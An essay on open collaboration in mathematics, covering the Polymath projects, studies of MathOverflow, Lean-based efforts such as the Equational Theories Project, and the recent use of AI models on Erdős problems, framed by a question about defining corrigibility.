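The Erdős discrepancy problem concerns endless sequences of +1s and −1s. For any step size d, you can add the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on, stopping wherever you like. Around 1932 Paul Erdős conjectured that no sequence keeps all these totals within a fixed limit. For example, if you add every term of the sequence +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, the total never gets more than 1 away from zero. But every second term is −1, so with d = 2 the total falls without limit.

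It takes only a few lines to show that a limit of 1 is impossible beyond 11 terms. After an even number of terms the total is even, so it has to be zero, and the terms must cancel in consecutive pairs. Suppose the first term is +1. Then:

- Term 2 is −1, to cancel term 1. With d = 2, term 4 must cancel term 2, so it is +1, and term 3 is −1.
- With d = 3, term 6 cancels term 3, so it is +1, and term 5 is −1.
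- With d = 5, term 10 cancels term 5, so it is +1, and term 9 is −1.
- With d = 6, term 12 must cancel term 6, so it is −1. But with d = 3 it must cancel term 9, so it is +1.

If the first term is −1, every sign flips and the same contradiction appears. For a limit of 2, Boris Konev and Alexei Lisitsa showed by computer in 2014 that the longest possible sequence has 1,160 terms. The output was about as large as Wikipedia, according to Quanta Magazine's *A Magical Answer to an 80-Year-Old Puzzle* (2015), and did not suggest how to solve the general problem.

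In late 2009, Gowers listed the conjecture as one of several candidates for a project. His post about it attracted nearly 150 comments, and on 6 January 2010 he announced that readers had clearly chosen it. The project ran through much of that year and revived briefly in 2012 before petering out, but by then it had changed what someone would need to prove to settle the conjecture.

The change involved completely multiplicative sequences, in which term nm equals term n times term m. For example, the sixth term is the second times the third. In such a sequence, the terms at positions d, 2d, 3d and so on are the original sequence with every term multiplied by term d. Every step size therefore gives the same totals, apart from the sign, so only the totals for d = 1 need to be studied.

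Most sequences aren't multiplicative, but the participants used Fourier analysis to show that any sequence with bounded totals could be turned into a random completely multiplicative one whose totals are bounded on average. The terms of this new sequence g are complex numbers of size 1, not just +1 and −1. So it would be enough to prove that, for every such g, the average of |g(1) + g(2) + … + g(n)|² grows without limit as n increases.

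Even this is difficult, because some multiplicative sequences have nearly bounded totals. In one example, a number gets +1 if it leaves remainder 1 on division by 3, and −1 if it leaves remainder 2. A multiple of 3 gets the value of the number that remains after all its factors of 3 are divided out. The total of the first n terms then equals the number of 1s when n is written in base three. It first reaches 2 at n = 4, which is 11 in base three, and doesn't reach 7 until n = 1,093.

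Tao compared the problem before the project to a smooth wrecking ball that nobody could pick up, an image he credits to Gowers. Afterwards, he said, it "had handles", but someone still had to build a crane. Kaisa Matomäki and Maksym Radziwiłł took the first step in January 2015, with a breakthrough in understanding how nearby terms of a multiplicative sequence are related. Tao began working with them on applications, and that September he compared one of these to a Sudoku puzzle on his blog. Uwe Stroinski, a Polymath5 participant, commented that the discrepancy problem had a similar flavour and asked whether the new method could help.

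Tao replied that he didn't think so, but later realised that he could prove the conjecture if he could control one complicated sum. He worked out how and submitted his paper less than two weeks after Stroinski's comment, according to Scientific American. His argument examines a sequence in chunks. At each chunk, either the totals get too large or the sequence's entropy, a measure of its randomness, falls by a definite amount. Entropy can't fall below zero, so the totals must eventually get too large. The density increment in Polymath1 works similarly, with a quantity that can't rise above 100 per cent.

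In *The Erdős discrepancy problem* (2015), Tao divides the proof into three ingredients. The first, a reduction, comes from Polymath5, and Tao took its proof from a page on the project's wiki. The second, from number theory, was new in 2015. The third rules out sequences resembling the base-three example and extends another Polymath5 argument. So Polymath5 supplied a good deal of the solution, even though the project had ended without solving the problem.

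The case supports working in public, for reasons beyond the number of people involved. A participant remembered the old problem and could put a question to the person best able to use it. But Tao had taken part in Polymath5 himself, so he would have known about the reduction even if the project had been private.

### Why other projects lost momentum

According to *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*, several projects began with about as much activity as Polymath1 but stalled because their promising ideas ran into obstacles that looked insurmountable and attention then fell below a critical mass. These two causes are hard to separate, since people tend to leave when progress slows, and their leaving slows it further.

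Anyone can find a large prime by testing random numbers until one passes. Polymath4 looked for a fast method that doesn't rely on chance, and it produced a useful partial result. Its participants found an unusually quick way to tell whether the number of primes in an interval is odd or even. If the number is odd, the interval contains at least one prime and one of its halves also contains an odd number, so repeated halving would isolate a prime. But the method has to start from an interval with an odd count, and the group had no sufficiently fast way to guarantee one. The project never beat the existing record for finding primes. In August 2009, while it was still getting under way, Tao wrote on the polymath blog that engaged leadership was "quite important" for making these efforts run smoothly.

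Polymath7 went quiet for many months after producing a plan that required a lot of labour. Under the hot spots conjecture, the hottest and coldest points of a flat plate with insulated edges should lie on its boundary as the plate approaches an even temperature. By September 2012 the group had an eight-step strategy for acute triangles. Participants would handle the extreme shapes by theory, then calculate the heat pattern for a fine mesh of other triangles, with rigorous limits on every error. Tao thought the strategy should work in principle, but called it "a substantial amount of effort" and hoped for something simpler.

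Activity picked up again in 2013, partly because of theoretical work outside the project. Bartłomiej Siudeja proved the conjecture for acute triangles with an angle of 30 degrees or less, and used some of the project's ideas in a separate publication, with permission. Judge and Mondal later proved it for all triangles.

Polymath12, which took on Rota's conjecture, lost some momentum less than three months after its launch. Timothy Chow had proposed the problem and emailed likely participants beforehand, and their replies were enthusiastic. He wrote that other priorities had perhaps intruded on the main participants, himself included (tchow8, 2017, *Rota's Basis Conjecture*). He didn't believe the group was stuck, and listed several leads. The conjecture starts with n bases of an n-dimensional space, where a basis is a set of n vectors from which every other vector can be built. If each basis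 is written as one row of a square grid, the conjecture is that the vectors within the rows can be rearranged so that every column is a basis too. In 2018, Bucić and his three colleagues showed how to obtain about n/2 such columns. The previous best was about n divided by its logarithm, a share of the grid that shrinks toward zero as n grows.

Polymath10 concerned sunflowers, which are collections of sets where every pair shares exactly the same elements. Erdős and Richard Rado conjectured how many sets of a given size guarantee a sunflower. The combinatorialist Gil Kalai opened the project on his blog with the post *Polymath10 is now open* (Kalai, 2015), but it didn't produce a proof. Four years later, Ryan Alweiss, Shachar Lovett, Kewen Wu and Jiapeng Zhang, working as an ordinary team, made the largest advance on the problem in decades.

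### Research compared with Olympiad problems

Tao also organised "mini-polymaths", which tackled problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in the same format. Participants always solved the problem within 48 hours. This gave researchers at Cornell University a useful comparison with the regular Polymath projects, because dozens of people had taken part in both. Everybody in a mini-polymath knew that a solution existed and that a talented teenager could find it, whereas the techniques available to a regular Polymath project might have been completely inadequate.

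*Internet Collaboration on Extremely Difficult Problems* (Kloumann, Tan and colleagues, 2016) found that a smaller group of people dominated the research discussions. Participants in these discussions also stayed closer to the wording of the original problem, were more polite and used the past tense more. The researchers trained an algorithm that could tell the two kinds of comment apart with close to 90 per cent accuracy without using any words related to the topic, even when the two comments had the same author and similar lengths.

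Comments arrived faster overall in the Olympiad discussions, but the fastest exchanges took place in the research projects. Activity in the research projects was concentrated among fewer people, probably because fewer have the background and time to stay with a research problem. The other participants may still have been necessary. In Polymath8, for instance, an improvement from someone who contributed to only one stage could lower the final bound.

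Kloumann and colleagues also tested whether algorithms or people could recognise a breakthrough from the discussion. They used algorithms to distinguish comments that participants had marked as highlights from other comments. The algorithms did significantly better than the baselines, but worse than they had at telling research discussions from Olympiad ones. The best algorithms did about as well as graduate students in applied mathematics. The content of a comment was a better guide to whether it was a highlight than the replies to it or the discussion before it.

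So the text of a comment does give some sign that it contains a breakthrough, and the person who wrote it may have known that it mattered. But the students were not participants, and they could have struggled because they hadn't followed the whole argument. The labels also record what participants considered important, which might differ from what a finished proof needed. With those limits, the experiment suggests that it is hard to judge how important an idea is, even in a field where people agree about whether a proof is correct. Kloumann and colleagues warn against generalising far beyond Polymath, whose rules encouraged people to post quickly instead of going away to think.

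### Doubts about the format, and Kalai's question

The Institute for Advanced Study held a discussion of Polymath in New York in October 2010. Gowers described the projects and his hopes for them, and the number theorist Peter Sarnak responded with some concerns, according to Kalai. Participants in Polymath8 later discussed several concerns that arose from that project in *The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project*.

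Some mathematicians feared that such a prominent project would discourage others from working on the subject. As counterevidence, Tao cites the many papers on prime gaps that other people published during and after the project. Maynard's experience supports both sides, because he tried to avoid the area the project was working on but still made the decisive advance in it.

Credit was another problem. Pace Nielsen, who did not yet have a permanent position, knew that his university's tenure committee might not count a paper published under a collective pseudonym. Maynard worried that hiring committees might not either. Participants' mistakes also stayed on the public record. Gergely Harcos posted several "proofs" of an inequality that turned out to be false, and said he didn't regret it, because this is how mathematics works.

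Kowalski was more concerned about errors that nobody notices. He checked the first Polymath8 paper line by line and found only one minor mistake, although the referees then found a few more. He doubted that an equally long paper would be as reliable without someone like Tao to guide it, if different people wrote the sections and nobody mastered the whole. Large groups can be good at checking, however. When Vinay Deolalikar claimed in 2010 to have proved that P ≠ NP, a conjecture about the limits of efficient computation, participants in a Polymath-style online discussion reached a strong consensus that the errors in his proof probably couldn't be fixed.

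All these projects had a problem to solve or an argument to check. In January 2014 Kalai asked whether a Polymath could develop a theory or a new area instead. He proposed studying the convex hulls of real algebraic varieties, such as curves and surfaces defined by polynomial equations. A convex hull is the smallest shape without dents that contains a given set, like a rubber band stretched around pins. Mathematicians already had a rich theory of the convex hulls of finite sets of points, but they had done much less on those of curves and surfaces.

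Kalai expected the first discussions to be about which questions to ask. He wanted the project to run longer and less intensively than earlier ones, so that people could join or start offshoots whenever they liked. In the same post, he suggested a separate thread where experts would share short, polished thoughts about the Riemann hypothesis without trying to prove it.

Neither proposal became one of the numbered projects. Every project from Polymath10 to Polymath16 started from a conjecture, a bound or a proof that somebody had already written down. The closest precedent for building a theory collaboratively is Polymath5, whose participants found a better question than the one they were given. But they could prove that an answer to the new question would settle the old one. People building a theory from scratch have no old question to test their definitions against, and may have to wait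 years to see whether anyone proves something interesting with those definitions.

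## MathOverflow and small research questions

The Polymath projects gathered people around one hard problem for weeks or months. On MathOverflow, mathematicians post thousands of much smaller problems, and a few people deal with each one, mostly within two days. They often have to work out what the asker means first, so the site is a useful test of whether strangers can clarify an idea in public.

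Graduate students at Berkeley started MathOverflow in 2009, and users had posted 22,531 questions by September 2011. The site works like Stack Overflow, its counterpart for programmers. Users answer questions and comment on questions and answers. They vote posts up or down, and the votes count toward the author's public reputation score. Users with enough reputation can edit other people's posts and vote to close a question to new answers.

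According to MathOverflow's *What topics can I ask about here?*, a typical question is "Can this hypothesis in that theorem be relaxed in this way?" Askers should be stuck on something they suspect other mathematicians can solve, and the question should have a specific answer. Users may close homework problems, requests to explain a whole topic and requests to check a proof. Askers can't simply request the solution to a famous open problem, but they can ask whether one step of a known approach would work. The software also discourages open-ended discussion, which the site's founders left to blogs and forums.

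Members have disputed some of these rules. In comments on an older version, preserved by MathOverflow (2013), the logician Joel David Hamkins wrote that he had never really agreed with the policy on open problems. He expected them to vary in difficulty and thought some might get solved on the site. Another member, David Speyer, had noticed that people were knowingly posting open problems anyway. Still, the site mostly selects questions that somebody is expected to be able to answer, so its success rate reflects the choice of questions as well as the skill of the people answering.

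### What mathematicians ask and how others reply

In *What does mathoverflow tell us about the production of mathematics?*, Martin and Pease (2013) examined 100 MathOverflow questions about group theory, the mathematical study of symmetry. They judged that 78 received a reasonable answer and another 12 a partial or otherwise helpful one. They suggest that askers had become good at choosing questions that suit the site.

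Thirty-six of the questions asked whether, or under what conditions, a statement was true. Another 28 described an object or phenomenon and asked what was known about it, and 14 asked for an example with particular properties. The rest included requests for formulas, references and alternative proofs.

People usually replied with a few relevant facts or a short chain of reasoning, and the replies rarely looked like a research paper. Of the responses, 56 per cent cited the literature and 34 per cent gave explicit examples of groups. Sometimes the cited paper didn't state the result the asker needed, but an expert could see that it followed from an intermediate step. People also shared knowledge that mathematicians seldom publish, such as why everyone had abandoned a certain approach. Martin and Pease conclude that the site works because people share information they already have, and others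 can readily check it.

Participants were relaxed about mistakes. They prefaced guesses with phrases such as "I may be wrong but", and in 37 per cent of the discussions somebody acknowledged an error. That figure leaves out cases where a reply merely refuted the asker's conjecture.

Martin and Pease saw little serious disagreement and little forming of new concepts and definitions, which takes considerable effort when mathematicians develop a new area. A preliminary look at other technical subjects on the site suggested the same. Their sample covered only two months of questions in one branch of mathematics, so it can't rule out exceptions, but it suggests that the site's high success rate comes from work quite unlike defining corrigibility.

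### Five ways to contribute

A question-and-answer site could succeed without collaboration if enough people read each question that one of them could answer it alone. Tausczik, Kittur and Kraut (2014), in *Collaborative Problem Solving*, examined how often people build on each other's work instead. They randomly sampled 150 questions, after excluding closed questions, reference requests and questions about matters such as careers or teaching. Four people with undergraduate-level mathematics classified the 737 contributions. Tausczik also interviewed 16 of the site's most active members, all men.

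The average question had 384 views and 4.23 contributors, and no question had more than 14 contributors. The median question received one answer, and only five questions received none. The researchers sorted the contributions into five types, which they call collaborative acts. They estimated how each type affected the best answer's score, which is its upvotes minus its downvotes.

| Collaborative act | Share of questions where it occurred | Effect on best score in the same hour | One hour later | Two hours later |
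|---|---|---|---|---|
| Providing information | 91.3% | +0.35 | | |
| Clarifying the question | 38.0% | −0.08 | −0.08 | +0.16 |
| Critiquing an answer | 45.3% | No clear effect | No clear effect | +0.08 |
| Revising an answer | 42.7% | +0.51 | | |
| Extending an answer | 22.0% | +0.43 | | |

Revising means correcting or improving an existing answer, and extending means adding a substantial new answer that uses earlier ideas. The researchers estimated delayed effects only for clarifications and critiques, which help mainly by prompting others to do better.

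One professor told Tausczik that askers are often "not even really sure of what question they want to ask". He recalled pushing one asker towards a related question, which he believed was the one they really meant. Another professor had answered a question partly to learn the material himself. He compared his first attempt to a B-minus paper and said the comments helped him raise it to an A-minus.

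To estimate the effects, Tausczik and colleagues followed each question hour by hour for its first two days. They compared each question with itself at different times, so the results don't simply reflect good questions attracting both more contributors and better answers. They also controlled for the previous hour's score and the question's age.

The estimates in the table are for contributions with the highest possible rating. The average piece of new information had a rating of 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1, which implies a gain of about 0.15 points. That is still large compared with the best score's average rise of 0.06 points an hour. Revisions and extensions did at least as well as new information, so the site does more than broadcast questions to individual experts.

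The pattern for clarifications also makes sense. Once somebody restates the question, readers may realise that the leading answer was about something else, and its score may fall until a better answer appears. But the three estimates for clarification add up to zero, so they show a recovery after an initial drop, which is weaker evidence than a net gain. A clarification might also make an answer more useful to the asker without attracting more votes.

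Votes are an imperfect measure of quality. Tausczik and colleagues used them because few people other than the voters can judge research mathematics. But Martin and Pease cite earlier work by Tausczik and James Pennebaker, who found that ratings were related to an author's publication record and to their reputation on the site. Well-known mathematicians may give better answers, or voters may trust them more. In the study by Tausczik and colleagues, the five acts together explained only 3.3 per cent of the variation in hourly changes in the score. The study also covers only one site and one subject, and the team didn't assume that the results would hold elsewhere.

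The exclusion of closed questions is an even bigger limitation for alignment. If nobody could make sense of a question, users would probably have closed it, which would have kept it out of the sample. So the 145 answered questions show how well people handle questions the site accepts, but they don't show how often people can make a vague question clear enough to answer.

Tausczik and colleagues also noticed that such sites generally give reputation points for answers but not for clarifications or critiques. They suggested awarding a flat number of points for such help, or a share of the credit for whatever it inspires. Clarification happened in more than a third of their sample even without that reward.

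By the time of the 2014 study, 66 journal articles or preprints had acknowledged contributions made on MathOverflow. That is a small number compared with more than 22,000 questions, but many questions were never meant to produce a paper, and people can learn from an answer without citing it. Occasionally a question leads to work beyond the site, and one led Terence Tao to start a much larger project.

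### "Is the theory of categories decidable?"

One thread in the sample shows how a group can turn a vague question into a precise one. It was about categories, which consist of objects, arrows between them, and a rule for combining consecutive arrows. Mathematicians prove many basic theorems about categories by "diagram chasing", which means drawing the objects and arrows and tracing what must happen along each path. This can be so routine that it seems a computer could do it.

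In *Is the theory of categories decidable?*, the user aorq asked whether a program could determine, in finite time, if any given statement in the theory is true. He was particularly interested in abelian categories, where arrows can be added much like matrices. He also asked how long such a program would take and, if none could exist, whether changing his assumptions would help.

A professor who signed himself PC objected that it was "not obvious how to formalize this decidability statement". He wanted a reply that at least gave the question a precise logical meaning. The answer depends on which statements the program must handle and on what it may assume about categories. Hamkins posted the first answer, which described two interpretations he considered totally different and solved the problem under each.

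François Dorais, another professor, thought the question "made perfect sense" and wrote down a precise version. He also pointed to a standard textbook for the axioms. The asker then added a clarification, which survives in the edit history. aorq wanted the program to accept statements like this one:

- Two rows of objects, A → B → C and A′ → B′ → C′, each form a short exact sequence, which means roughly that the middle object is built from the outer two.
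- Arrows from A to A′, B to B′ and C to C′ fit together with the rows, so that different routes through the diagram agree.
- If the arrows from A to A′ and from C to C′ can be reversed, so can the one from B to B′.

The example helped because anyone who proposed a formal language could check whether it could express this statement. Hamkins agreed that Dorais had probably found the best way to think about the question, and tried to connect it to part of his own first answer. Dorais replied, "I don't think it's that easy". For a few hours it was unclear which version of the question was right and whether Hamkins's original answer was good enough. The two eventually posted conceptually equivalent solutions at the same time.

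*Is the theory of categories decidable?* (2010), a repost of the revised solution, explains why the general answer is no. If a category has only one object and every arrow can be undone, its arrows form a group. A single sentence in the language of categories can state both conditions, so any statement about groups can be turned into one about categories by adding those conditions at the front as an "if" clause. A program that could decide every statement about categories could therefore decide every statement about groups.

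Logicians already knew that no program can do that, because no program can decide every statement in arithmetic, and arithmetic can be encoded in a group. One such group consists of all the ways of rearranging the whole numbers, with "shift everything by n places" standing for the number n. A shift by 2 followed by a shift by 3 is a shift by 5, so combining shifts adds their numbers. Divisibility can be translated in a similar way.

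This didn't settle the asker's narrower question, because a program that can't handle every statement might still handle every diagram-chasing statement. The one-object trick doesn't work for abelian categories, because they must contain a zero object, and a category with only that object has just one arrow. Neither Hamkins nor Dorais was an expert in the mathematics this case required. A day later Bjorn Poonen, a professor with that expertise, completed the solution with an answer he described as building on theirs.

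The narrower problem is undecidable too. Suppose a diagram has one object with several reversible arrows from it to itself, and certain chains of these arrows are equal. Deciding whether two other chains must be equal in every abelian category is the same as the word problem for groups, which no program can solve in general.

Nine people contributed to the thread, three of them substantially. Nobody assigned the work, but the early comments, which solved nothing themselves, helped Poonen see exactly which part remained unsolved.

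This was real conceptual progress, but it relied on existing work. Logicians had defined decidability decades earlier, and Dorais could take his axioms from a textbook. The participants only had to choose among well-understood definitions and combine them. The asker could also explain what he had meant and, if two readings were both reasonable, choose which one to work on.

People trying to define corrigibility have less to work with. They can use the agent with a loose wire as a test case, much as aorq used his diagram, but the person asking has no authority to overrule a reader who rejects the test. LessWrong later added its own question-and-answer feature, but that doesn't supply the missing definitions.

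The asker's last suggestion, to change the assumptions until the problem became decidable, was harder to handle in a thread because it required designing a suitable language. A similar task took a full research paper, *A First Order Theory of Diagram Chasing* (2023), which presents a formal language meant to capture the essence of diagram chases and examines which parts of the resulting theory a computer can decide.

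### Taking the question to an AI model instead

By 2026 mathematicians could ask a language model many of these questions. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking models for references, explanations of unfamiliar mathematics, counterexamples and proofs, which covers much of Martin and Pease's list. In *Care for a little more AI?*, Duminil-Copin (2026) says the best models have encyclopedic knowledge of his field and neighbouring ones, while he sometimes struggles to remember his own proofs. If MathOverflow works mainly because some reader already knows the relevant fact, a model with such broad knowledge is a close substitute for it.

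Models can also do some of the criticism. When one produces a promising argument, Idrissi asks two or three others what is wrong with it, then reads it critically himself. He finds that their objections often save him time, but he doesn't treat their agreement as settling the matter.

The effect has been drastic on the programmers' site Stack Overflow, which received 109,120 new questions in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 969 in September 2026 (Cornelißen, *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat*, 2026). Monthly questions had already been falling from a peak of 207,169 in March 2014. The most skilled contributors may be leaving fastest. *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (The News International, 2026) reports that Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland tracked 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that those with high reputations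 were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

It is unclear how closely MathOverflow has followed. Its questions are harder, and its users are a small community of professionals, many of whom know each other offline, so they may have other reasons to stay. But losing even a few experts could matter more there, since the category theory thread needed one particular specialist to finish it. MathOverflow is a nonprofit that has depended on the Stack Exchange network for hosting since 2013, according to its *Help center*.

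*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (2026) offers some evidence about posts written with AI by tracking words typical of language models across the network. Their use rose on sites with a lot of computer code, but the amount of mathematical notation on a site did not predict the change after adjusting for other differences. This would be expected for the early period, because the model available in 2022 was poor at mathematics. The data also leave out deleted answers, including any that moderators removed because they suspected a model had written them.

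MathOverflow's moderators are likely to delete AI-generated mathematics, along with any reputation it earned, although they tolerate AI help with grammar or translation if the author discloses it. MathOverflow's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?* justifies the rule partly on the grounds that AI can't consistently answer the kind of question the site gets, which is out of date. In February 2026, entrants in a challenge called First Proof were already using AI models on ten research-level questions, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), and by August Duminil-Copin considered the best models far better than himself at many mathematical tasks.

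The policy's other argument has held up better. People who post on MathOverflow probably have access to the same models as everyone else, so they are likely to be there for an expert's opinion. A mathematician who asks a model in private may well get a faster answer, and may even get help in stating the question. But nobody in Poonen's position can see the exchange and notice what is still unsolved.

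## Open mathematics with proof checkers and AI

People on MathOverflow and in the Polymath projects checked arguments by reading them. Terence Tao came to see this as a basic weakness of Polymath, according to the journalist Kevin Hartnett in *How Terry Tao Became an Evangelist for AI in Math*. Each extra participant made both lucky ideas and mistakes more likely. The only safeguard was a moderator who checked everything, so a project could grow only as fast as one or two people could read the contributions.

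On a panel of prizewinning mathematicians in 2014, Tao predicted that hundreds of people would one day work together on a single project and that computers would check their results. The other panellists found this preposterous. Within ten years he was organising projects of this kind, though with dozens of people rather than hundreds.

### How a proof assistant replaces the moderator

A mathematician who uses a proof assistant such as Lean writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language. The software accepts the proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms, and results it has already checked. Other people can then rely on the theorem without reading the proof or knowing who wrote it.

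Tao learned Lean in October 2023 by formalising a short proof about an inequality, which he had written in response to a MathOverflow question. He thought it might take a week, but it took nearly a month. The hard steps were easy to formalise, but the obvious ones took more work because he had to find a result in Lean's library to justify the claim that three numbers greater than 1 add up to at least 3. He also had to specify whether each 3 was a natural number, an integer or a real number.

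Such details can change what a theorem means. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so "2 − 3 = 0" is true for natural numbers but false for integers. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the statement as written, but a person still has to check that the statement means what everyone intended.

On 9 November 2023, Tao, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green and Freddie Manners posted a proof of the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture, which concerns sets whose pairs of members have few different sums. Ten numbers picked at random from a large range form 45 pairs, and nearly all of those pairs will have different sums. The numbers from 1 to 10 also form 45 pairs but give only 17 different sums, from 3 to 19. Roughly, the conjecture is that a set with so few sums must closely resemble a highly structured one.

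Four days later Tao invited volunteers to help him formalise the proof. Within a day Yaël Dillies, a PhD student, set up a rough blueprint that divided the proof into 13 sections. Tao then listed the definitions and lemmas (intermediate results) in each section. A lemma in an ordinary paper might have a 20-line proof, but he split the argument into lemmas with proofs of about five lines each.

On 22 November Tao posted a list of 22 lemmas still to be formalized in Lean and asked people to claim them. One PhD student took a fact about the entropy of a random variable, and another took the general fibring identity. Once a lemma's proof had passed Lean's check, everyone else could build on it. By the end of the month Tao was writing little code himself and had more volunteers than tasks. When he thought of one more small job, Kim Morrison finished it in 46 minutes. The project took about three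 weeks.

Gowers had concluded from Polymath1 that even a small contribution requires an understanding of the big picture. The volunteers here could contribute without that understanding because four experts had already found the proof and one of them had divided it into parts. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative behind Lean's library, pointed out that Tao had received so much help because the project was high-profile, and that it was unclear how employers would credit young mathematicians for formalising other people's proofs. Tao offered to mention their contributions in letters of reference.

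### The Equational Theories Project

In September 2024 Tao began a project to test whether the method also works when nobody has a proof to start from. He took the idea from a MathOverflow question about how two algebraic laws are related, and extended it to thousands of laws.

The laws concern magmas, which are sets with an operation, written ◇, that combines any two members and gives a member of the set. A law is an equation that must hold whichever members you choose. For example, the commutative law, x ◇ y = y ◇ x, uses the operation twice, and the associative law, x ◇ (y ◇ z) = (x ◇ y) ◇ z, uses it four times. *The Equational Theories Project* (Bolan, Breitner and colleagues, 2025) counts 4,694 laws that use the operation at most four times. One law implies another if every magma that obeys the first also obeys the second. The project aimed to decide whether each law implies each of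 the others, which makes 4,694 × 4,693, or 22,028,942, possible implications.

Some implications are easy to prove. In the project's numbering, law 41 is x ◇ x = y ◇ z, and law 46 is x ◇ y = z ◇ w. Suppose a magma obeys law 41, and pick any member a. Every product then equals a ◇ a. Any two products are therefore equal, so the magma also obeys law 46.

To refute an implication, you need a magma that satisfies the first law but not the second. For example, the associative law doesn't imply the commutative law. One counterexample is the set containing 0 and 1, with x ◇ y always equal to x. Both sides of the associative law reduce to x, so that law holds. But 0 ◇ 1 is 0 and 1 ◇ 0 is 1, so the commutative law fails.

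A single magma can refute many implications, since no law it obeys can imply a law it breaks. If it obeys 100 of the laws and breaks the other 4,594, it rules out 459,400 implications. Participants wrote short programs to test millions of small magmas, and within days they had settled more than 99 per cent of the cases. The rest took much longer, according to Hartnett's figures.

| Date | Implications still unsettled |
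|---|---|
| 25 September 2024 | 22,028,942 |
| A few days later | Under 1 per cent |
| About a month after the start | 238 |
| Late November | 138 |
| New year 2025 | About 30 |
| End of March | 4 |
| 14 April | 0 |

About 37 per cent of the implications were true. Participants had to prove only 10,657 directly, because the rest followed from them. For instance, if law A implies law B and B implies C, then A implies C. Automated theorem provers, programs that search for proofs without human help, quickly found a set of implications from which all the other true ones followed.

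Many of the true implications are also fairly trivial. In the law x = y ◇ z, x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so every member of the magma must equal the same product, and the magma can have only one member. The project found 1,496 laws with this consequence. A magma with one member obeys every law, so each of these laws implies every other law on the project's list. These implications make up about 86 per cent of the true ones.

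People contributed more to refuting the false implications. They devised families of magmas for programs to search, such as those where x ◇ y = ax + by for fixed values of a and b. Perhaps two dozen refutations each needed their own delicate construction. The hardest, showing that law 1729 doesn't imply law 817, took several months, and several contributors wrote the final proof in just over 4,000 lines of Lean. The group also set out to determine which implications hold in every finite magma, and settled all but one question and its mirror image. Nobody knows whether law 677 implies law 255 in every finite magma, although the participants suspect that it doesn't.

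More than fifty people from varied academic and professional backgrounds contributed. They discussed ideas in a chat forum, and the organisers listed tasks on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Software let only one person claim a task at a time. When that person submitted a proof, Lean checked it, and another program made sure it didn't rely on unapproved assumptions. Organisers also reviewed submissions, but they didn't have to vouch for the mathematics. Tao wrote that much of the project's activity was by then happening without his full knowledge. He took this as a sign of success, though it would have been alarming in a Polymath project.

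The team trying to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has since adopted the same workflow. Bolan and colleagues compare their project to the Busy Beaver Challenge, another crowdsourced effort, which found the longest time that a certain kind of five-state program can run before it stops. Its participants analysed about 180 million programs and checked the final proof with a different proof assistant. Both problems split naturally into millions of cases, which is rare even in mathematics.

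The mathematician John Baez said that Equational Theories "seems like a colossal waste of time to me", though he added that he felt the same way about college football. Some of the later work was more interesting than he expected. Mathematicians use group cohomology to describe when and how they can enlarge a group. To refute some difficult implications from one law to another, participants developed a version for magmas, which let them extend a magma that obeyed both laws into a larger one that obeyed only the first. Tao asked Baez, an expert on cohomology, whether he had seen this version before, and Baez said he had not.

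So an open project did produce a new concept, although none of its tasks was to find one. The participants needed it for a specific purpose, and could tell that the definition worked when it refuted an implication. They had less success with a secondary aim, turning the results into a reliable benchmark for theorem provers. Bolan and colleagues report that nobody involved had the expertise to develop one to the standard the field expects.

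### Thomas Bloom's list of Erdős problems

Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems in papers and letters. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, began collecting them for his own use and put the list online, thinking perhaps nobody else would look at it. Erdős had stated some of the problems ambiguously, so Bloom had to work out the most sensible version of each, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He couldn't ask Erdős, who died in 1996, what he had meant, whereas the person who asked whether category theory is decidable could explain his question. The site therefore began with some conceptual work by one expert, before anyone else joined in.

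Bloom added comments in August 2025, when the list had nearly 1,000 problems. Activity grew slowly at first. In October Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier, commented on Problem 1102. It concerns sets of whole numbers with no repeated prime factors, such as 30, which is 2 × 3 × 5. In early November he posted some progress, made without AI. Tao replied later that day that the argument had a flaw, but after a quick exchange van Doorn persuaded him that it was correct.

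Gowers already knew the handful of people who did most of the work on Polymath1. Van Doorn had no such connections, and he says the collaboration would have been impossible without the site's comments. His case is therefore better evidence for openness than Polymath1. The two collaborators didn't need a proof assistant, because they knew enough of the same mathematics to settle their disagreement by talking.

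AI models came into use at about the same time. One evening in October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University noticed that Problem 339 looked too easy to be open, and ChatGPT directed him to an existing solution. *AI uncovers solutions to Erdős problems, moving closer to transforming math* (Howlett, 2026) reports that by February 2026, AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column, mostly by finding old results like this one. Google's Gemini found one solution in an offhand remark in a 1981 paper.

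Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, two friends in their early twenties, wanted GPT-5.2 to find new proofs, but it made little headway if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they made the problems sound easier than they were. On Christmas morning, Barreto posted a solution to Problem 333 and wrote that he believed it was the first by an AI working autonomously on an Erdős problem that no human had resolved. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had resolved the problem in a 1977 paper. A proof assistant could not have caught this mistake, because it only checks whether a proof is valid.

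By 4 January they had a solution to Problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier one. Barreto used a second AI tool, Aristotle, to certify the logic. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then had ChatGPT write up the formalised result and posted it online. Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to verify the models' solutions, but with Barreto's help he has found people who can. In May the two co-authored a paper on Problem 1196 with Tao and other established mathematicians.

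Other users were less careful. Bloom complained that people were posting papers of 100 to 200 pages after asking an AI to generate the proof, check it and write it up. "But no human has read it, and no human is going to read it," he said. Entrants to First Proof, the challenge held in February, often couldn't judge their models' answers, so the organisers had to check every submission. One organiser, Lauren Williams, said a model would offer a confident solution 90 per cent of the time.

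Tao's old bottleneck had come back because anyone could submit a proof to an open site and AI had made long proofs very easy to produce. A site can keep out wrong proofs by accepting only those that Lean has checked. But a person still has to decide whether the formal statement matches the problem, whether the result is new and whether it is worth reading.

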